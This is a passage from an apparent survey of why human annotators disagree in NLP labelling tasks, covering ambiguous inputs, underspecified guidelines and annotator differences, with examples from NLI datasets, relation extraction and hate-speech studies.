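An item from Liu and colleagues' own dataset shows what separate readings look like. The premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is "John and Anna are not a couple." Of nine crowd workers, five chose neutral and four chose contradiction. Liu and colleagues then replaced the premise with a clearer one. When John and Anna were "married to each other", all nine workers chose contradiction. When they were "both married", seven chose neutral and two chose entailment. The original vote looks like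 a mixture of these two results:

P(label) = Σ P(reading) × P(label given that reading)

If four of the nine workers had a married couple in mind, the expected vote is about four for contradiction, four for neutral and one for entailment, which is close to the actual vote. The 44 per cent who chose contradiction had a different situation in mind from the others, and that percentage probably doesn't reflect how confident each of them was.

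For items like the one about Sir James, Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the share of entailment votes can represent how strongly an individual annotator believes the hypothesis. This seems too simple. If all 100 workers thought it 80 per cent likely that Sir James agreed, and all required the same certainty before choosing entailment, they would all choose the same label. The votes split only if workers differ in how likely they think the hypothesis is or in how much certainty they require.

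The distinction affects what a model should learn. If people share an uncertain inference, it makes sense for a model to be uncertain too. If they have different readings, a single set of probabilities hides that each reading has a fairly clear answer, and listing the readings would be more useful. Jiang and de Marneffe proposed distinguishing the two cases by letting annotators choose several labels, use a slider or explain their answers, but they left this to future work.

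### Rewriting the ambiguous sentence

The married couple example comes from AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 NLI items that Liu and colleagues built to study ambiguity. Each item has a set of labels instead of a single gold label. About 35 per cent of the items have more than one label, and these also have a rewritten version for each reading. The researchers wrote or selected 142 items themselves. For the rest, they gave a language model groups of items similar to ones that annotators had disagreed on and had it write more. Two linguistics students independently labelled each new item, and one of the researchers combined their answers.

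Liu and colleagues had nine crowd workers label each of the ambiguous items. The workers first chose a single label in the usual way. They then saw three interpretations of the ambiguous sentence (usually two real ones and a distractor) and marked those they considered possible. Finally, they labelled the item again with each interpretation in place of the original sentence. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.12 on the original items and 0.67 on the rewritten ones.

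This is the best evidence that the input can cause disagreement, because only the wording changed while the workers, labels and instructions stayed the same. But the workers had just seen the rival interpretations, which may have made them more careful. And because the dataset was built to contain ambiguous sentences, we can't use the experiment to estimate how often ambiguity causes disagreement in a dataset like MNLI.

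On average, 94 per cent of the workers accepted every genuine interpretation of a sentence. Two people who gave different labels to the original item may therefore have agreed entirely about what it could mean, and differed only because each had to pick one label.

### How many kinds of ambiguity are there?

Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of about 100 ambiguous items by type. The largest group, about 45 per cent, was pragmatic, meaning the ambiguity concerned what a speaker would normally convey by the sentence. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Lexical ambiguity made up 20 per cent, syntactic ambiguity 9 per cent and scopal ambiguity 8 per cent. The rest were coreference, figurative language and a mixed category.

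*A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to eleven types. The table gives one example of each from the paper.

| Type | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "We finally reached the bank" | a financial institution or a riverside |
| Syntactic | "The girl hit the boy with the book" | who had the book |
| Scopal | "every student read two poems" | whether they all read the same two |
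| Elliptical | "Peter walked his dog, and Dan did, too" | whose dog Dan walked |
| Collective or distributive | "The students wrote a paper" | one paper together or one each |
| Implicative | "some gems in this box are fake" | whether all of them might be |
| Presuppositional | "Jane left early too" | whether someone else left early, or Jane did something else as well |
| Idiomatic | "kick the bucket" | dying or kicking |
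| Coreferential | "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney" | who upset Courtney |
| Generic or non-generic | "dinosaurs ate kelp" | a general habit or a particular meal |
| Type or token | "I paid for the same car" | the same model or the same vehicle |

Jayaweera and Dorr combined these types with Jiang and de Marneffe's under four headings: lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic. They hope researchers can develop a suitable detection method for each.

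The taxonomies differ about what belongs to the input. Jiang and de Marneffe assign coreference to the guidelines, because annotators could follow a rule about when two phrases refer to the same thing. Li and colleagues treat an unclear pronoun as ambiguity in the text. Probabilistic enrichment, the largest category in the MNLI sample, is not among their eleven types. Leaving it out seems reasonable, since Sir James's nod doesn't give the sentence two meanings the way "bank" does.

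### Can language models find the ambiguity?

In 2023, GPT-4 usually failed to explain the ambiguity in AmbiEnt items. Crowd workers accepted its rewrites for 32 per cent of the items they checked, compared with 90 per cent for the dataset's own rewrites. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on a small set of AmbiEnt items and allowed them to answer "ambiguous". The models gave that answer for between 0 and 21 per cent of the ambiguous items, depending on the model and the prompt.

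Shore and colleagues also tested sentences with an unclear pronoun, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him." The models could detect the ambiguity in these sentences, but only by getting more of the clear ones wrong. With one prompt, GPT-4o recognised over 99 per cent of the ambiguous sentences but answered only 5 per cent of the clear ones correctly. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 73 per cent on the ambiguous sentences and 42 per cent on the clear ones. People scored 78 and 77 per cent, though the scoring helped them. They could answer "probably Matthew", which counted as noticing the ambiguity in an unclear sentence and as a correct answer in a clear one.

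How well models detect ambiguity depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) reports that models called a pronoun ambiguous every time when asked directly, but almost never picked the ambiguous option from a list of possible referents. According to *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), tests that demand a one-word answer can make models look worse than they are, although detection remained hard even when the models could reason first. Newer models do well when told what to look for. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 92 per cent of the ambiguities that researchers had planted in business tasks, but it had been told that each task contained exactly three. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave models including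 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ambiguous requests without such a hint. They tended to answer immediately and often made a wrong assumption about what the user meant.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, found a better way to use the models. Their method first has a language model mark phrases that could have several meanings and write clarifications for each. A model then answers the question many times under every combination of clarifications. The total uncertainty in its answers has two parts:

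H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

Here x is the item, Y is the answer and C is the clarification. H is entropy, which Nie and colleagues used to measure the spread of human votes. I is the amount of uncertainty that clarification removes, and the last term is the average uncertainty that remains. Suppose a model answers "neutral" half the time and "contradiction" half the time, so that H is 1 bit. If it always answers "contradiction" under one clarification and always "neutral" under the other, all of that uncertainty comes from the input, whereas none of it does if the model stays evenly split under both. This is much like the distinction between separate readings and a shared uncertain inference, but applied to a model's answers instead of people's.

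On AmbiEnt, with GPT-5.4 mini, this method gave an ambiguous item a higher score than an unambiguous one in about 78 per cent of random pairs. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and the other uncertainty scores Lee and colleagues tried achieved between 49 and 59. In 2025 Jayaweera and Dorr knew of no system that specifically identified ambiguous NLI items, so this is progress. However, the method locates the ambiguous phrase without identifying the type of ambiguity. More capable models have appeared since these tests, and the best current ones would probably do better.

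### Does the ambiguity belong to the text alone?

Jayaweera and Dorr want NLI systems to detect ambiguity first, then identify the type of ambiguity, write out each reading and label it. They focus on the input because they think it is the most reliable sign that people really interpret a text differently. They set guideline problems aside as fixable, and see annotators' habits as a mixture of legitimate differences and mistakes, such as choosing entailment because two sentences share many words. But ambiguity in a text exists before anyone labels it, and researchers can look for it without knowing who the annotators were or what instructions they had.

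This is sensible practical advice, because many datasets include little or no information about their annotators, and the text may be all that a researcher has. Text-only detection also has uses outside annotation. Liu and colleagues applied a model trained on NLI data to political claims, and it flagged 89 per cent of those that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. Fact-checkers had described only 12 per cent of all the flagged claims that way, although some of the rest turned out to be ambiguous on inspection.

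It is harder to defend the stronger claim that this kind of disagreement comes from the text and not from the reader or the task. In one of Jayaweera and Dorr's examples, a speaker thinks a report shows an unusually productive and successful year, and the hypothesis is that the report shows "we need to be productive to have a successful year". They explain that the label depends on whether the annotator finds this link between productivity and success plausible. But that is a belief about the world, and annotators' beliefs belong to a different corner of the triangle.

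In another example from Jayaweera and Dorr, an organisation hopes to "bring on another 25 or 35 people" when its new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. They attribute the variation to the language, not to the annotators' background. But annotators will find a waiting list quite likely if they imagine a nursery, and not if they imagine a company hiring staff.

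The task's standard of proof also affects whether annotators disagree. Suppose three readers think the chance of a waiting list is 60, 75 and 90 per cent. If the guidelines define entailment as "more likely than not", all three will choose entailment. If they require near certainty, all three will choose neutral. The readers will disagree only if the standard is in between, such as 80 per cent. The sentence is the same in every case, so its wording alone can't explain the disagreement.

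Jayaweera and Dorr's argument works much better for "John and Anna are married". The sentence has two meanings, and most of the disagreement disappeared once the wording made clear which one applied. Jayaweera and Dorr support their focus on ambiguity with Jiang and de Marneffe's finding that it is the most common source of disagreement. But nearly half of those cases are probabilistic enrichment, which could just as well be attributed to the guidelines.

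It is also not always obvious from a text whether it is ambiguous, and even experts with a shared procedure can disagree about which readings a sentence has. When four of Liu and colleagues' own experts labelled the same 50 AmbiEnt items, their agreement on whether "neutral" belonged in the label set was only 0.44 by kappa.

### How much can logical words predict?

If the input causes much of the disagreement, we should be able to predict some of it from the text. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested this with features that a simple program can find, such as negation, quantifiers and monotonicity.

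Monotonicity describes whether a sentence stays true when a more general or more specific word replaces one of its words. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", so the position of "dogs" is upward monotone. "No dogs bark" does not entail "No animals bark", but it does entail "No puppies bark", so the position of "dogs" is downward monotone. With "most dogs", neither replacement is guaranteed to keep the sentence true. People who usually check whether a hypothesis restates the premise in more general words could go wrong with "no" or "most", so one might expect these words to cause more disagreement.

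Choi's program looked for such words in 3,113 ChaosNLI items, about half of them from SNLI and half from MNLI. It classified 2,558 hypotheses as purely upward and the other 555 as downward, non-monotone or mixed. The outcome was the entropy of each item's 100 labels, and the main question was how much of the variation in entropy the features could explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(H − Ĥ)² / Σ(H − H̄)²

H is an item's actual entropy, Ĥ is the predicted entropy and H̄ is the average over all items. R² is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The monotonicity class of the hypothesis explained 3.3 per cent of the variation. All 20 features from both sentences explained 5.0 per cent on items that the statistical model had not seen. The typical prediction error would then be only about 2.5 per cent smaller than the error from always guessing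 the average. When Choi used the features to separate items with above-median entropy from the rest, they ranked a random pair correctly about 61 per cent of the time.

One item shows why the features do so badly. The premise is that tourist information offices "can be very helpful", and the hypothesis is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." The workers cast 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction, which is close to the greatest possible disagreement. Yet the hypothesis contains no word that would make it anything other than upward.

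As a group, the upward hypotheses attracted somewhat less disagreement than the others, but even this result is shaky. Part of the difference arose because SNLI items are mostly upward and have lower entropy in general. In a regression that controlled for this, hypotheses outside the upward class had about 0.03 bits more entropy, while the difference between SNLI and MNLI was about 0.25 bits. The program also made mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as if it meant "not much". Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and calculated that errors at the rate found in that sample could account for most of the group difference, depending on which items they affected.

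The input may still matter a lot despite these results, because Choi's features cover only a narrow part of it. They leave out vague words, most implicatures and the plausibility of an inference. In AmbiEnt, too, syntactic and scopal ambiguity made up only about 16 per cent of the sample, far less than pragmatic ambiguity. The features might also explain more in a dataset that, unlike ChaosNLI, includes easy items.

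Finding out which items will divide annotators still requires collecting several labels for each, as Choi concludes. A better predictor would have to detect that "can be very helpful" may suggest that some offices aren't helpful, and estimate how many readers will infer this.

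## When do the guidelines cause the disagreement?

Two annotators can understand an item in the same way and still label it differently because the guidelines don't specify which label to use. This is guideline underspecification. Being able to settle the label with an extra rule, without changing the item, is only weak evidence of it, because a project can always impose such a rule. Writing the rule out and examining its drawbacks is more informative.

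### Three gaps in the NLI guidelines

Jiang and de Marneffe found three gaps of this kind in their MNLI sample. The most common is coreference, or whether two phrases refer to the same thing. In one item, the premise is that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built something for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. Of the 100 ChaosNLI workers, 45 chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. If both sentences are about the same prime minister, the label is contradiction, because he can't be both her father and her husband. But the two men could have held the office at different times, in which case the label is neutral.

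A rule for this case might be to assume that both sentences describe the same people and events, and that any office they mention had one holder. The item would then be labeled a contradiction, even though both statements could be true. A fact-checking system trained on such labels might reject a correct claim just because its source names a different office-holder. The rule also wouldn't explain the 24 votes for entailment, which neither assumption supports. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that these workers may have overlooked a small addition to the premise, which is a habit of annotators rather than a gap in the guidelines.

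Even annotators who assume coreference can disagree about the point of a sentence. In another example, the premise is "Unfortunately, the magnet schools began the undoing of desegregation in Charlotte", and the hypothesis is that desegregation was ending "thanks to the magnet schools". Most workers (81) chose entailment, since the schools have the same effect in both sentences. Another 13 chose contradiction, presumably because "unfortunately" and "thanks to" express opposite attitudes. Telling annotators to ignore the writer's attitude would settle this, but the dataset could then no longer test whether a model can detect attitudes.

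Temporal reference concerns the time at which annotators should judge the hypothesis. In Jiang and de Marneffe's example, the premise is that co-requesters cannot restrict the timing of a product's release after it is issued. The hypothesis leaves out "after it is issued", so it is true of the time after the product comes out, but the premise doesn't cover what the co-requesters can do before then. A rule could require annotators to judge the hypothesis at the time the premise describes. That would make the label entailment, but it would also teach a system that it can safely drop a time limit, which a program that summarises contracts should not do. The rule would add little in this case, because 90 of the 100 workers chose entailment without it.

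The same rule would only partly settle an item that Jayaweera and Dorr discuss. In the premise, you are halfway to the subway one bright autumn morning when you decide to walk to work. The hypothesis is "You wake up early and decide to walk instead of take the subway." Jayaweera and Dorr explain that the label is contradiction if the decision in the hypothesis comes before the commute and entailment if it comes during the commute. The rule would place it during the commute. But the premise doesn't mention waking up early, so a strict annotator could still choose neutral.

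The last gap concerns hypotheses that are questions. One premise contains the question "How did you get it?", and the hypothesis is "How did you get your hands on this object?" The workers cast 45 votes for entailment, 52 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. A question is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what these labels mean here. Jiang and de Marneffe mention Groenendijk and Stokhof's definition, under which one question entails another if every answer to the first also answers the second. Guidelines could adopt this definition and label everything else neutral.

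Such a rule would be hard to apply. Jiang and de Marneffe think some annotators already follow something like it, and give the example of "do you have small kids" and "Do you have any children?", which 65 workers labelled as entailment. Strictly speaking, the definition doesn't support that label, because "yes" to the first question answers the second but "no" does not, since the person may have older children. The rule would also leave no use for the contradiction label, because the definition doesn't separate neutral pairs from contradictory ones. Workers nevertheless cast 40 votes for contradiction for "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", perhaps because one noun had replaced another. It would be simpler to leave out hypotheses that are questions, but this would remove about 4 per cent of the sample and some of the variety that MNLI's makers wanted.

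### Unclear instructions and unsuitable labels

Clearer wording can't fully solve the problem with questions, because the three NLI labels are made for statements. The referent corner of the triangle originally held the meaning of the labels and now usually holds the guidelines, so it covers two different problems. A project should explain the labels better if annotators don't understand them, but change the labels or the data if the labels don't fit the data.

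Aroyo and Welty ran into both faults in their medical project. Short definitions had cleared up the confusion over "diagnose", but they helped much less with inverse relations, such as "treats" and "treated by", which early versions of the task offered as separate choices. Most of the disagreement was between a relation and its inverse, and individual workers often chose both. Aroyo and Welty tried explaining inverses in several ways, saw only a slight improvement, and removed the inverses from the list.

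Workers could also choose "other" if the two terms were related but none of the listed relations applied. In a trial with 30 sentences and 16 relations, workers chose "other" most often, so Aroyo and Welty concluded that the relations did not suit the sentences. They could not have learned this from a single label per sentence. They then examined the sentences labelled "other" to see what relations these expressed, and revised the list.

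A longer list of relations can create new confusion. When Aroyo and Welty added "side effect", annotators confused it with "cause". They also could not find medical texts that expressed "manifestation" according to the medical database's very precise definition.

NLI annotators have no "other" option, so they probably use neutral instead, especially when the instructions describe it as "neither", as ChaosNLI's did. Nearly everyone chose neutral for the fragment "profit rather", perhaps because no other label applied. A label set can therefore be unsuitable for an item even when annotators agree.

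### The case for repairing the guidelines

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti argue in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (2021) that disagreement is a sign that the task was badly designed or described, unless the project set out to collect different views. This goes further than Jayaweera and Dorr, who only regard guideline problems as fixable. Suppose annotators have to judge whether two words are similar. Some researchers count "car" and "bicycle" as similar because both are vehicles, while others mean synonyms such as "mug" and "cup". Annotators who use different standards will disagree even if they understand the words in the same way, so the project should tell them which standard to use.

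Oortwijn and colleagues want complete agreement in any dataset that serves as a ground truth. They object to discarding disputed items, because this leaves open what a system should do with them, and to letting one person decide, because that hides the defects in the task. In the procedure they propose, the researchers define the question and the task, write guidelines, and make sure everyone understands the key concepts the same way. The annotators then label the items independently, compare their labels and look for the cause of each disagreement. The cause may be an unclear task or guideline, uneven expertise, inconsistent labelling by one person, a different interpretation of the text, or a simple mistake. If the guidelines need drastic changes, the annotators will probably have to label everything again, including the items they agreed on.

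In one test, annotators read paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and judged how much evidence each contained about his view of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Kappa was about 0.65 after independent labelling and 1 after the discussions. Some disagreements arose because Quine was describing other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that such paragraphs don't count as evidence. Another team checked articles in a history of philosophy journal for features such as "wide-scope" historical claims, without first agreeing on what made a claim wide-scope. Kappa was about 0.45 on the two questions about these claims, compared with 0.71 overall.

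The journal example is good evidence that undefined terms cause disagreement. But the annotators attributed only 21 per cent of their disagreements to an unclear task or guidelines, and 62 per cent to inconsistent labelling, so better instructions might have prevented only a minority of them. A kappa of 1 is also less impressive than it looks, because the procedure is meant to continue until everyone agrees. It would be more convincing if new annotators reached the same labels from the written guidelines alone.

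### The case against stricter rules

Aroyo and Welty accept that detailed guidelines reduce disagreement but deny that they improve the labels. Their best-known example comes from the 2002 guidelines for ACE, a series of standard datasets for relation extraction. One rule was that "geographic relations are assumed to be static". According to the guidelines, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" therefore expresses the relation "located" between her and the capital. On one clear reading, she has left the capital, so annotators who follow the rule will agree on a label that is wrong.

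The 2013 report gives another example, from guidelines for labelling a speaker's attitude to an event. Annotators had to label "Mary will meet the president tomorrow" as a firm belief and not as an intention, "even though other interpretations can be argued". Aroyo and Welty call this "perfuming" the annotation process. It improves the agreement score, but annotators have to make choices they may not believe in, and the labels no longer show which sentences were unclear. Detailed rules also take a long time to write (more than a year for the ACE guidelines), and crowd workers won't read long instructions.

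The Lewinsky example shows that annotators can agree on inaccurate labels. It doesn't show that detailed rules generally make labels worse, because a better rule could have had annotators record where she was when she spoke. Aroyo and Welty support their case with examples, not a controlled comparison of short and long guidelines. They also added definitions themselves, because they wanted disagreement to come from the language and "not from misunderstanding the task".

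Both sides would therefore correct a misunderstood instruction. They disagree about items that remain unclear even when everyone understands the task. Oortwijn and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which annotators were asked how many missiles explode and answered "some", "most" and "all". "Some" is right if the question is about missiles that actually explode, while "most" and "all" fit if it is about their potential to explode. Oortwijn and colleagues would have the guidelines specify which is meant. They admit that this isn't enough, because faulty missiles are meant to explode but lack the potential to do so. They would therefore add a further rule. Aroyo and Welty would keep the spread of answers, because it shows that the statement is vague.

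As one concession to this view, Oortwijn and colleagues recommend an "ambiguous" label so that annotators don't have to force a decision. They also ask annotators to specify the source of the ambiguity, so that the label doesn't hide poor instructions. Annotators can then reach complete agreement even when an item has more than one reading, by agreeing that it does.

### Asking for opinions or enforcing a policy

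Whether a project should try to remove disagreement depends partly on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set by the guidelines. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

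A descriptive dataset needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population, and its makers can't easily tell a sincere opinion from a mistake. A prescriptive project has to choose whose view to enforce, and may ignore minorities when it does. Its written rules let outsiders see and challenge that view, but they can become very long and never cover every case. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of rules, according to a 2021 leak.

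To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but the groups had different instructions.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
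| Control | same as the prescriptive group | a short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 74 per cent agreement gives such a low kappa because chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent. Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. The control group had the prescriptive question and a definition, but its members agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. The control annotators probably fell back on their own views.

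This is strong evidence that guidelines can cause disagreement or remove it, because the posts were the same and the annotators were randomly assigned their instructions. It also suggests that a short definition may not be enough for a contentious subject. But Röttger and colleagues measured only whether annotators agreed with each other, so the experiment can't show whether detailed rules make labels more accurate. The prescriptive labels are better for a company if the annotators applied its policy correctly, but worse for a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful, because the guidelines suppressed differences of opinion.

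The distinction therefore settles the part of the dispute about purpose. It doesn't justify the ACE rule, since people who use a dataset of locations presumably want to know where someone is. Even when prescriptive guidelines are clear and annotators follow them consistently, the labels can be unfit for their purpose.

NLI doesn't clearly belong to either approach, because it relies on ordinary readers' inferences, which suggests a survey, but gives each item a single gold label, as a policy would suggest. Röttger and colleagues call datasets that do neither properly "an undesirable middle ground". MNLI's one-line label descriptions resemble the control group's definition, although its workers also had pages of frequently asked questions.

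*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects don't record which guideline an annotator relied on for a label. It proposes that prescriptive projects require annotators to report this, which would make gaps in the rules easier to find. If two people label an item differently and cite different rules, the rules may conflict. If they cite the same rule, it may be vague, or they may have understood the item differently.

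### Does revising the guidelines improve the labels?

Guidelines often need revision. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training AI models, cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines from major NLP venues, in which 77 per cent of the guidelines had at least one of eight kinds of flaw. The flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing rules for unusual cases, but also problems such as ethical oversights, so the figure overstates how many guidelines were underspecified.

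Several recent projects use language models to find the gaps. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two experts who had spent six months developing a codebook, or set of guidelines, for labelling teaching strategies in tutoring sessions. He and colleagues went back to the earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 utterances. They measured disagreement about each utterance by

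D = −(Σ p log₂ p) / log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over the labels, and n is the number of models. This is the entropy used for ChaosNLI, rescaled so that it is 1 when every model chooses a different label. An even split between two labels gives 1 / log₂ 6, or about 0.39.

The experts then helped to revise the codebook in one of three ways. They edited changes that a language model had drafted, answered questions it generated about the disputed cases, or labelled disputed cases themselves and explained their reasons, which a model turned into rules. Labels with reasons worked best, producing a codebook with which models matched the experts' consensus labels on 64.9 per cent of a separate test set. The figure was 60.5 per cent for the best version of the question method and 57.8 per cent for the original codebook, which had taken six months. The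 revision took the experts only a few additional hours. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without any correct labels did worse than the original codebook. Disagreement between models can show where a rule is missing, but somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

The six-month codebook did surprisingly badly, given that the same experts produced the consensus labels during the same months. Perhaps its wording suited people better than models. The experts also probably settled some points in their weekly meetings without writing them down. If so, their agreement with each other would have made the guidelines look clearer than they were, and the same may be true of the team that reached a kappa of 1 on Quine.

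Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, had a language model revise the guidelines, but gave it gold labels to learn from. The task was to mark names of diseases and other biomedical terms. A model labelled ten documents, and the program found the most frequent type of mismatch with the gold labels. The model then explained the pattern, wrote a general rule with exceptions and added it to the guidelines. These steps were repeated until a revision no longer helped. One new rule was to mark each condition in a list such as "anemia, lymphadenopathy, rash" when it describes a patient or syndrome. Kim and colleagues report that such revisions improved results on 100 other documents, though they see substantial room for improvement.

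The procedure measured success by how closely the model's labels matched the existing gold labels. That is the right measure for reproducing a dataset's conventions, but it can't show whether the conventions are sensible. If the ACE labels had been the standard, the same procedure would probably have produced the rule about static geography and scored it as an improvement. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that inconsistent gold labels, as well as ambiguous instructions, can cause poor agreement, and recommends that researchers inspect the disagreements before they change anything.

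Some disagreement remains after researchers revise their guidelines. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tested its guidelines on about 50 items, filled the gaps, and then had five people label each item. On average, all five chose different labels for only about 1 per cent of items. The paper takes this as a sign that the remaining disagreement is not mainly due to unclear guidelines. But an unclear rule is more likely to split people between two labels than among five, as the NLI examples show. Even if five annotators picked at random from five labels, all of them would differ only about 4 per cent of the time. To find out how much the guidelines still contribute, researchers would have to give different versions to comparable groups, as Röttger and colleagues did, because labels alone can't reveal the effect of instructions that everyone follows.

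## What do the annotators themselves contribute?

Two annotators can read the same sentence under the same guidelines and still choose different labels. The annotator corner of the triangle covers at least four causes that lie in the annotators themselves. Annotators differ in what they know. They have different values and positions in society, which affect what they find offensive. They also have different labelling habits, such as being strict or lenient about small differences in wording, and they are sometimes careless.

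No version of the framework gives all four equal weight. Aroyo and Welty built their worker scores to catch carelessness, and discussed knowledge separately when they compared experts with the crowd. Jiang and de Marneffe list only two labelling habits. Jayaweera and Dorr define the corner more broadly, as differences in background knowledge, beliefs, attention and understanding of the task, but also discuss only those two habits in detail. Khurana and colleagues concentrate on social position, experience and emotional state. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of disagreement research, Xu and Jurgens (2026) distinguish membership of social groups, inconsistency (including annotators who contradict themselves), and individual traits such as moral values.

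The source of a disagreement matters because a project should remove careless labels, but may lose what it wanted to measure if it also removes labels that reflect specialist knowledge or minority values. Differences in how annotators understand the task could equally be attributed to the guidelines, since vague instructions allow different readings.

### Small additions and similar wording

The more common of the two NLI habits is to accept a hypothesis that adds a little to the premise. In one item, the premise is that 58 per cent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis repeats this but adds "said the report". The premise doesn't mention a report, so the strict label is neutral. Yet 97 of the 100 ChaosNLI workers chose entailment. They were much less willing to accept some other additions:

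| Added words | Role in the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said the report" | an aside at the end | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| "American" | describes the subject, "current history" | 32 | 67 | 1 |
| "all year round" | qualifies a whole claim about hiring windsurfing equipment | 7 | 93 | 0 |

Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more easily the further it is from the main point of the sentence. These three items fit that explanation, but they also differ in how plausible the addition is. For example, beach hire often closes for the winter, whereas figures about hospital beds usually come from a report.

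The other habit is to choose entailment because two sentences share many words. In one example, the premise is that something sounds convincing "in the mouths of the white townsfolk" of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The premise describes how the claim sounds when they make it and leaves open whether they believe it, but 68 workers chose entailment, 27 neutral and 5 contradiction. Models trained on MNLI learn the same shortcut, and Jiang and de Marneffe think the models may have picked it up partly from the annotators.

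Jayaweera and Dorr regard differences in how strictly annotators judge entailment as legitimate variation, because annotators can reasonably apply a stricter or looser standard. They consider it more likely to be an error when annotators go by similar wording, because those annotators are judging the form of the sentences instead of their meaning.

The principle is sound, but it applies to an annotator's reasons, which a label doesn't reveal. Jiang and de Marneffe think some people may accept small additions because they aren't paying enough attention, which would make the label an error. Conversely, an annotator might choose entailment for the Salisbury item, reasoning that people who make a claim sound convincing usually believe it. That is an ordinary inference from the premise, however many words the sentences share.

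In Jayaweera and Dorr's example of word overlap, the premise is that sunlight turned the auburn of a woman's hair to gold, and the hypothesis is "The auburn of her hair became golden then the sunlight hit it." They think the meaning suggests contradiction, presumably because the hypothesis puts the change of colour before the sunlight. But "then" looks like a misprint for "when". If annotators read it as "when", they had a good reason to choose entailment, and the disagreement comes from a flaw in the input.

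Even legitimate variation can produce labels that are wrong for a particular use. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that developers use NLI models to check whether a generated summary is faithful to its source. A model that has learned to accept "said the report" could approve a summary that mentions a made-up report.

### When knowledge helps and when it misleads

Aroyo and Welty compared medical experts with 30 crowd workers per sentence. The crowd's labels covered 91 per cent of the experts' labels, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 30 people who can each choose several relations will cover most of a short list between them. On the 30 per cent of sentences where the experts agreed, the crowd's most popular label matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. That is a stricter test, although those sentences were probably the easiest.

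The crowd's slightly higher average accuracy is due entirely to the vague relation "associated with". Over the other eleven relations, the experts averaged 0.84 and the crowd 0.80. So medical knowledge helped a little, even though it led experts to read unstated relations into sentences, as with haemophilia.

Expertise can also change what people think is worth labelling. Aroyo and Welty cite a study of video archives in which the professional vocabulary contained only 14 per cent of the tags that lay users searched for. The two groups were interested in different things, though neither was wrong about the videos.

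Knowledge more clearly helps when an item's meaning depends on context that outsiders lack. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) studied 1,851 tweets with images from a network of young people in Chicago with ties to gangs. A local violence prevention organisation chose two Black Chicagoans for their knowledge of the community, and they labelled the tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. Two social work students also labelled the tweets, after spending a week studying some of the users' profiles and then labelling 100 practice posts.

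Interviews with the two community members showed what the students had missed. One recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and therefore labelled the photo as loss. Both saw at once that the faces in a drawing were those of local rappers who had been killed. They could also tell a hand sign that shows allegiance to a gang from one that insults it. An outsider might find such an image ambiguous, or not notice its second meaning.

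The correlations between the labels suggest this knowledge mattered mainly for aggression. A correlation of 1 means the labels always matched, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Comparison | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two community members | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and community members, each pair's labels merged | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

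For loss and substance use, agreement between the two pairs was at least as high as agreement within each pair. Even for aggression, background may not explain the whole difference. The students followed a structured procedure, whereas the community members received no definitions, because Patton and colleagues wanted to learn how they understood the terms. With only two people on each side, personal differences could also be responsible. The community members, though well informed, admitted that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

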